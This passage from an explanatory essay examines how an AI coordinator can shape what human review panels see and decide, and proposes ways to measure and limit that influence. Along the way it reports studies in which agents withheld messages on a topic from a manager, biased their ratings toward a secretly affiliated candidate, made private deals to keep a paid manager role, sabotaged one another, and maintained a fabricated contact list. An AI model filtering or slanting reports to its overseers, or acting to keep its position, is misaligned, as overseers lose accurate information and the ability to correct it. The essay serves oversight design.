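The model assumes that *E* depends on the superior's own effort. This fits the shop badly, because much of what the panel knows in an oversight pipeline comes from the coordinator, whose summaries therefore also help determine *E*. A full and accurate summary makes the panel better informed and reduces the coordinator's real authority. A thin summary leaves the panel less informed and increases that authority, even if the coordinator kept it short only to save the panel's time.

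### Overloaded reviewers and the law

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review them. It describes several ways review can then become a formality. Reviewers come to trust automated outputs too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills needed to spot an error. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, each of these lowers *E*, and each can continue for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong.

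For these mechanisms, Reid and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation and a 2022 literature review on over-reliance on AI. Both predate today's agent teams. They make it likely that reviewers will rely too much on such teams, but we can't estimate from them how far a panel's catch rate would fall, or whether the drop from 90 to 70 percent in the shop's example is realistic.

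Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules so that people can concentrate on the rest. This would lighten the workload of the shop's panel, but it would also give the coordinator more influence if the coordinator decides which actions count as low-risk.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should be aware of automation bias. The duty would probably cover a pipeline that sorted job applications for a hiring panel, but not the shop's login fix.

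The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the human oversight obligations unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

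A company could follow much of Article 14 and still leave its overseers poorly informed. Powers to override and stop a system are formal authority. The requirement that people understand the system is closer to *E*, but the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review and no minimum for how much of the underlying record they must read. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the human in the loop "needs a real job". An employee who approves 40 one-line descriptions before lunch may have little real influence over the actions described, despite having the power to stop every one.

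### Accident, instruction and intent

A coordinator that does not tell its human overseers about eight harmful actions may not be trying to influence their decisions. It might have misjudged the risks or run into a length limit.

Reid and colleagues describe how AI agents misled one another for days, apparently without meaning to. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organizing an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of replying that there was no list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A coordinator could produce a false record for its overseers in the same way.

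Which flags a coordinator drops is some evidence of why it drops them. If it drops 40 percent of flags regardless of topic, it is probably careless or overloaded. If it drops most flags about refunds and hardly any others, the cause is specific to that topic, but it could be an instruction from the company that runs the coordinator or a habit from training.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured this kind of selective loss. An agent sorted 20 emails for a product manager. It could forward a message, mark it urgent, draft a reply or archive it. The agent's prompt named a sensitive topic, such as billing complaints, and the wording ranged from a ban on treating the topic differently to permission to hide messages about it. The researchers measured how often the agent kept back messages on that topic that the manager should have seen, then subtracted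 the rate for other important messages to remove ordinary carelessness from the score.

Six models behaved differently when they had permission to hide messages. Llama 3.3 70B held back messages on the topic 72 percentage points more often than other messages. The gap was 25 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and between 25 and 72 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed essentially no gap. When the prompt banned special treatment, the gap was below 6 points for five of the models but still 20 points for Llama.

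This agent does a coordinator's job on a small scale, since it decides what a person sees and has no vote. In the test, some models filtered selectively when their instructions allowed it, and one did so even against instructions. The prompt always named the topic, so the test doesn't show that models develop a goal of filtering by themselves. Zaman and colleagues make no claims about what the models intended. They also list the identifiers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for the models they call GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those two results may come from older versions.

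The same paper includes a committee test that is less informative about this subject, although it sounds more relevant. Five agents rate four candidates, for example for a job or a grant, and one agent has a secret affiliation with a candidate. The agents rate the candidates privately, discuss them for two rounds and rate them again. The main measure is how much higher the affiliated agent rates that candidate than comparable ones on a 20-point scale. It uses the ratings from before the discussion, so it doesn't capture any influence on the other agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias reached 19.7 points when the prompt permitted manipulation.

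That bias is striking, but it appears in the secretly affiliated agent's own vote. A coordinator with the same affiliation would have no rating to inflate, so it would have to influence the other agents. The main measure can't show whether an agent would try that or whether it would succeed.

A model's behavior in one test also can't be used to predict its behavior in another. Across five of the paper's tasks, including the committee, the rankings of models from most to least manipulative were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that sorts email faithfully might therefore still run a committee badly.

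### What agents do to keep a position

A coordinator might also steer a group's decisions to keep its role. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied something like this in a game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each agent does best by contributing nothing. A manager sees what each agent gave and can punish or reward individual agents, while the others see only the total. In most versions, the agents elect the manager every five rounds, and candidates may send private offers to voters.

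When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made private deals. With a salary of five tokens per round, Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 turns and Claude's from 20 to 23.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 also began making deals. GPT-4o made none with or without the salary. Groups made up of a single model kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs only 8.3 percent of the time.

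The deals are reasonable evidence that attaching a reward to a position changes how models behave in it. But the rules invited candidates to make private offers, so the agents didn't have to come up with the idea. The elections are harder to interpret, because groups that never replace a manager may be under that manager's influence, or they may be satisfied, or models may tend to vote for whoever already has the job.

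The manager also differs from a coordinator in that it plays the game, can fine the others, and can vote for itself. The results can be unstable too. With no manager and no messages between agents, Gemini contributed something 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another, although the settings appear to be identical. I would therefore read little into modest differences between conditions.

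The salary result may matter for oversight pipelines, though neither paper tests this. If a developer trained a coordinator on how often people approved its requests, the training would reward descriptions that are easy to approve. The coordinator could learn to write them without any plan to mislead the panel.

### Who coordinates and who checks

Developers' own accounts show that the agent that organizes a team need not control the checks on it. In the run that Martin describes, one agent led and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to split the proof into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The lead organized a great deal, but three separate checks examined the work:

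- A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
- A monitor reviewed each of the team's actions afterward.
- A grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to the shared project.

None of these had to rely on the lead's account of what the helpers were doing. The lead could have wasted the team's time by dividing the work poorly, but it couldn't have gotten a false proof accepted by describing it well, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The shop's panel has no program that can check whether resetting 40,000 accounts is a good idea.

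Anthropic divided the work differently when it had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents coordinated through a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws. The arbiter did the same filtering as the shop's coordinator in step 3, though it didn't organize the search. Someone who read only the accepted findings wouldn't learn about a real flaw that the arbiter had rejected.

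In another of Anthropic's experiments, teams of agents built a computer game. Under one version of the prompt, one agent was "CEO" and the others were to take assignments from it. The games were about equally bad with and without a CEO. An agent's formal rank is thus a poor guide to its influence, and an arbiter that assigns no work could affect what people see more than a CEO does. Both accounts describe one developer's experiments, so we can't infer from them how most companies arrange such teams.

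### One coordinator or several

Running everything through one coordinator can make a group of agents easier to oversee. If any two of 1,000 agents can exchange messages directly, overseers have 499,500 possible pairs to watch, compared with 999 connections if all messages go through one agent. Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents share a task, the reasons for a decision end up scattered across their separate logs. An investigator may then be unable to say which agent caused a failure.

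Teams can also do badly with nobody in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents had to share something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the groups did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Naming a team leader and stating the priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget, but other settings needed different fixes. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same piece of software, without telling them about one another, they began to sabotage each other's work. A coordinator that assigned compatible tasks could have prevented this.

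The case against a single coordinator is that its mistakes reach everyone and are hard to catch. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an agent that carried out the plan, and a critic. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

An overseer who hears from only one coordinator also has no other reports to check its account against. Anthropic tested models that could make such comparisons, having them make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports partly overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent.

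A second coordinator would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose each coordinator independently sends the panel 60 percent of harmful actions, and the panel reviews whatever either one sends. Both would miss only 16 percent of harmful actions, and the panel would stop about 76 percent of the harm instead of 54 if it kept its catch rate. But it would have to read about 63 requests instead of 40, which might lower that rate. If the two coordinators always made the same choices, the second would add nothing. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, so real pairs probably fall somewhere in between.

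The shop can resolve much of the disagreement by separating keeping the record from deciding who reads it. Martin's 1,000 agents logged finished work and shared notes in a common database, so they had a central record without sending every message through the lead. Auditors benefit from having such a record, but the coordinator gets its influence by selecting and describing what the panel sees. A single coordinator makes auditing easier only if the auditor can also see what the coordinator received. In the shop's case, the eight missing actions are among the 60 flags that the coordinator cleared, and they do not appear in the 40 requests that reached the panel.

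## Measuring and limiting a coordinator's influence

One way to measure a coordinator's influence is to run the same decision many times with each of two coordinators, keeping the voters and evidence fixed, and compare how often each option wins.

| Outcome | Coordinator A | Coordinator B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Replace | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Switch off | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

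The differences add up to 40 points, but a run that moves from patching to replacement is counted twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other, so the total is halved to 20. This figure, called the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of results match and 100 if they have no outcome in common. Here, at least 20 runs in every 100 would have to end differently to turn A's results into B's.

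If the shop tests several decisions, it should calculate the distance for each one and then average the distances. If it pooled the results first, a coordinator that pushes toward patching in one case and away from it in another would look neutral.

To isolate the effect of the coordinator's summary, the shop can give every run the same stored reports, as in the surgery experiment, and vary only the summary. This test doesn't measure any influence the coordinator has by choosing what to investigate.

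### Variation without a swap

Chance alone produces some distance. Two batches of 20 runs with coordinator A would differ by about 14 points on average. Batches of 100 would differ by about 6.5 points, and batches of 1,000 by about 2. The shop therefore needs repeated runs with the same coordinator as a baseline. A distance of 20 points would be unusual by chance with 100 runs per coordinator, but not with 20.

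Small changes in wording or format can change what a group of language models decides. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) describes experiments in which committees of five agents discussed 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds each. In one set-up, the committees ran on a small model with all randomness removed, so identical inputs gave identical discussions. Rewording or reformatting a scenario, without changing its facts or options, still made the committees' preferences drift apart over the rounds and often changed the final recommendation.

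Committees running GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's service gave different results from identical inputs, even at a setting that many users expect to remove nearly all randomness. For one health scenario, the estimated growth rates imply that the gap between repeated runs grew from round 3 to round 20 by a factor of about 1.5 when the agents had no special roles, about 2.5 when they had roles, and about 5 when they were different models without roles.

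This matters for the influence test because a new coordinator always changes the text that voters read. The shop should also run coordinator A with its messages paraphrased. If paraphrasing changes the results as much as switching to B does, the panel is unstable, and the test gives little reason to think that B favors a different option.

### Choosing the replacement

The result also depends on what replaces the coordinator. In *Agents that Matter*, systems built around an orchestrator had little or no success at their tasks without one. This shows that these systems need an orchestrator, but not that the particular one they have steers them. When agents kept their roles but ran on a different underlying model, the measured importance was spread much more evenly across the team on a planning benchmark. Replacement is the more useful test for an organization that will have some coordinator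 anyway.

Asking a model to guess what would have happened takes less compute than rerunning the system, but it is unreliable. On the same planning benchmark, models were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases when predicting how the team would do without certain agents. In most of these errors, the model predicted success but the real system failed.

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more extreme replacement. It rewrites an agent's output to be as different as possible while still being a valid reply, then measures how much the system's final output changes. The result is closer to a coordinator's potential influence than to its actual influence. The method also compares the meaning of whole texts, so a long report might count as nearly unchanged even if its recommendation switched from patching to replacement.

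Close decisions are the best to test. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that facilitators tended to cause larger shifts for charities whose funding varied more from person to person when there was no facilitator.

### A safeguard for each lever

A safeguard works if it brings the distance between coordinators down toward the baseline. Each of the seven levers has at least one candidate.

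| Lever | Safeguard | Cost | What the coordinator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Ranked ballots on all options at once | Voters must compare every option | Influence the rankings through its summary |
| Proposals and defaults | A default fixed beforehand | The default may suit the case badly | Describe the default as better or worse than it is |
| Option set | A right for voters to add options | Longer ballots and near-duplicates | Describe the added options unfavorably |
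| Information | Access to the original messages | Reading time | Choose what the workers investigate |
| Wording | Several orders and wordings | Several ballots per voter | Use the same slant in every version |
| Conduct of the discussion | Turn-taking fixed by ordinary code | Less room to respond to a good objection | Write one-sided questions |
| Reporting upward | A second summary by a rival coordinator | More for the overseer to read | Omit whatever the rival also omits |

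Ranked ballots remove the need to choose an order of votes, but someone still has to choose how to count the ballots. For the nine reviewers who were split among deploying, pausing and canceling, counting only first choices selects deployment, while comparing the options in pairs selects a pause. The shop should therefore fix the counting rule before the coordinator sees any rankings. The ballots that agents can use in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) include ranked voting, approval voting and a rule that gives each agent 25 points to divide among the options.

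If the group has to vote in sequence, the amendment procedure leaves less room for control than the successive procedure. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) describes a third variant, the full-amendment procedure. Compared with either of the others on the same agenda, it picks the same winner or one that a majority prefers.

Control over the order of voting may matter less in practice than the theorems suggest. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) shows that a computer can quickly find an agenda that makes a chosen option win, if one exists, but such agendas were very rare in real voting data. The analysis assumes a fixed set of options, so it is less reassuring about a coordinator that can write new ones.

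A fixed default stops the coordinator from threatening voters with a worse one. It works best if the middle voter finds it acceptable, because a bad default lets the coordinator pass more extreme proposals. Letting voters reopen any decision would also weaken a coordinator, but the shop needs to close the security hole eventually.

Reading the original messages would have shown the reviewers that the patch failed on older phones. But longer records may make a group less stable. When Shimao and colleagues let agents see 3 earlier arguments instead of 15, repeated runs of the same committee diverged more slowly in all four scenarios tested. One compromise is to give reviewers all the findings but only the latest round of arguments.

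A rival coordinator is most useful if it has a reason to look for what the first one left out, so the shop could tell it to make the best case against the leading option. It should also run on a different model, because copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

Neither summary helps with actions that both coordinators hold back, since the panel can only stop actions that reach it. The shop could have a script send the panel a random sample of cleared flags. In the earlier example, the coordinator cleared 60 flags, eight of them for harmful actions. A sample of ten would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one of the eight.

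Three options have six possible orders, but three rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. With two wordings, every reviewer would fill in six ballots. Averaging these ballots hides whether a reviewer's choice depends on the version, so the manager should be told when it does. The shop must again allow for ordinary variation between repeated answers. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics tests, models abandoned 48.3 percent of their wrong choices when the order of the solutions was reversed, but they also abandoned 44.2 percent when simply asked again.

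If the number of rounds is fixed, the coordinator can't end the discussion when its favorite option is ahead. A fixed limit may cut off some useful discussion, but code can also follow a rule about when to reopen it, as the situational program did. Skipping discussion altogether suits some models better than others. In legal reasoning tests, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with about 8 billion parameters did better when they worked separately and then voted. Models with 30 billion or more generally did better when they had to agree on one conclusion.

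### One plain argument for each answer

Lee and colleagues tested a safeguard against the influence of repetition and style. Their method groups several models' solutions by answer and keeps one solution for each answer. A model rewrites these in the same plain prose, and each participating model chooses one. If they disagree, each chooses again with the strongest rival answer repeated, and choices that stay the same count for more.

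The experiments used 220 competition problems and teams of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A correct answer appeared among the solutions 83.6 percent of the time, but a majority vote chose it 72.2 percent of the time. The new method recovered 53.6 percent of the correct answers that the majority vote had missed and kept 98.4 percent of those the vote had found. Its average accuracy was 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method that didn't require knowing which model was strongest.

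The rewriting accounts for only part of this gain. On problems where the models initially disagreed, leaving out the rewriting lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 61.3 percent. When the models still disagreed after choosing, the second look raised accuracy from 37.6 to 41.6 percent.

The method also moves some influence to the model that does the rewriting. Accuracy was similar with different rewriters, which is encouraging, but they were rewriting mathematical solutions, which leave less room for slant than a case for patching a login. The answers also appeared in order of how many solutions supported them, so their position still gave a clue to their popularity.

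### Choosing between proposing and voting

A group can also take away the coordinator's right to propose. In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025), each participant first chooses whether to make a proposal or keep the right to vote. The procedure then draws two proposals at random, and the participants who kept their votes choose between them by majority. If there is only one proposal, it takes effect without a vote. If there are none, the procedure picks one participant's ideal outcome at random.

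Suppose the shop's reviewers again want to spend 30, 50 and 70 hours on the login. If only the middle reviewer proposes, the result is 50 hours. The reviewer who wants 70 can't improve on this by proposing too. The only remaining voter, who wants 30, would reject anything above 50, and anything below 50 would be worse for the reviewer who wants 70. The middle reviewer has no reason to switch to voting either, because nobody would then be proposing and the choice would be random. The earlier coordinator, with a default of 20 hours, got the same panel to approve 80.

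Gersbach proves that this outcome, with only the middle participant proposing, is an equilibrium for any odd number of participants. In other words, nobody can do better by changing course alone. The outcome is also the Condorcet winner. The proof relies on these conditions:

- The options lie on a single scale.
- Each participant has one ideal point and dislikes equal distances on either side of it equally.
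- Everyone knows everyone else's ideal point.
- A participant who expects the same result from proposing and voting chooses to vote.

With an even number of participants, there is an equilibrium in which the two in the middle both propose and each has a 50% chance of winning, but there can be worse equilibria. In one of Gersbach's examples, converted to hours, four reviewers want 10, 20, 80 and 90. If the two at the extremes propose, the other two split their votes and a coin toss decides. Nobody can gain by acting differently alone, even though 10 hours would lose to 20 by three votes to one and 90 would lose to 80 by the same margin. Gersbach's remedy is to add an artificial voter when the number is even and to hold further votes until one proposal is left. The middle participant's proposal is then the only equilibrium.

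Under these conditions, the shop could more simply have a script ask each reviewer for a number of hours and use the middle answer. A reviewer who wants 70 hours can't raise a lower middle answer by saying 90. Gersbach's procedure was designed for groups that have no central authority to collect the figures, but an agent system may have one. The result also covers only one scale, so it doesn't apply to a package of cost, downtime and risk.

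In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) study a series of votes with a new, randomly drawn proposer each round. A proposer who suggests something extreme risks having the next one pull the result to the other side of the middle, so most proposers do better by suggesting the middle itself. When the electorate is large, the options lie on a single scale and preferences aren't too lopsided, the group reaches the Condorcet winner within a few rounds, often two, whether voters are sincere or strategic.

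### Why no procedure is fully neutral

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on any rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet these conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.
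- No single voter always gets their way.

Taking a majority vote on each pair meets all three conditions, but for the shop's original cycle it produces a circle instead of a ranking. Many rules avoid such circles by giving up the second condition. Adding or removing a third option can then change which of the other two ranks higher, so whoever controls the list of options has some influence over the result. Because the shop's cycle is perfectly balanced, a rule that treats all voters and all options alike can only declare a tie, and the result then depends on the tie-breaker.

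In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about voters. Suppose a rule always uses the voters' rankings to pick one winner, and at least three options can win. Then either one voter always decides, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

For example, in a Borda count with four options, each ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first place to last. Suppose the product and security reviewers both rank patching first, then a second login step, then switching off, then replacement. The reliability reviewer's true order is replacement, then a second login step, then patching, then switching off.

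| Option | Points with honest ballots | Points if the reliability reviewer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7 | 6 |
| Second login step | 6 | 7 |
| Replace | 3 | 2 |
| Switch off | 2 | 3 |

The reliability reviewer moves the second login step to first place and patching to last. This replaces patching with an option the reviewer likes better, without a coordinator's help.

Removing the coordinator's discretion can make it easier for reviewers to benefit from ranking options falsely. A reviewer who knows all the options and the counting rule can work out which false ranking would help, and a coordinator with some discretion could respond by calling another vote. Voters who have the right to add options can also add one just to create a majority cycle, like the trial release in the earlier example.

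Such manipulation isn't always practical. Bredereck and colleagues found in real voting data that manipulating the amendment and successive procedures took a coalition of more than half the voters on average. This offers some protection in a parliament with rival parties, but less on a panel of identical models, which might all submit the same false ranking without arranging it.

### What a group loses without a coordinator

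One objection to these safeguards is that a coordinator's discretion is useful. Someone has to cut a long list of options, notice who hasn't spoken and end the discussion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a coordinator without a vote can help.

In one experiment, 138 groups of three people did a hidden-profile task, in which each group had to pool its members' facts to identify the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 facilitated two thirds of the groups. It could summarize the discussion, encourage quiet members or argue for an alternative, and it decided when to do so. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

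| Facilitation | Groups that unanimously chose the right candidate | Facts held by one person that came out about that candidate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

The gain of about 24 points is large, but its size is uncertain because there were so few groups. Some of it may come from greater agreement, since facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. The increase in shared facts was statistically significant only when the facilitator wrote to the whole group.

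The experiment compared having this facilitator with having none, so it doesn't show how much of the facilitator's value depends on letting it choose when and how to step in. A script that asked each person to list their facts before the discussion might do as well or better. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1 agents, forcing every agent to state its facts worked far better than adding an agent that summarized.

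None of the facilitator's three jobs required control over the ballot, the default or the closing time, so the shop could leave those to code and let its coordinator summarize, question and encourage. For a long list of options, the coordinator could propose a shortlist, and any reviewer could restore an option to it. A reviewer could also have the right to one extra round of discussion. The coordinator would still influence the result through its summaries and questions, so the shop would have to keep measuring that influence.
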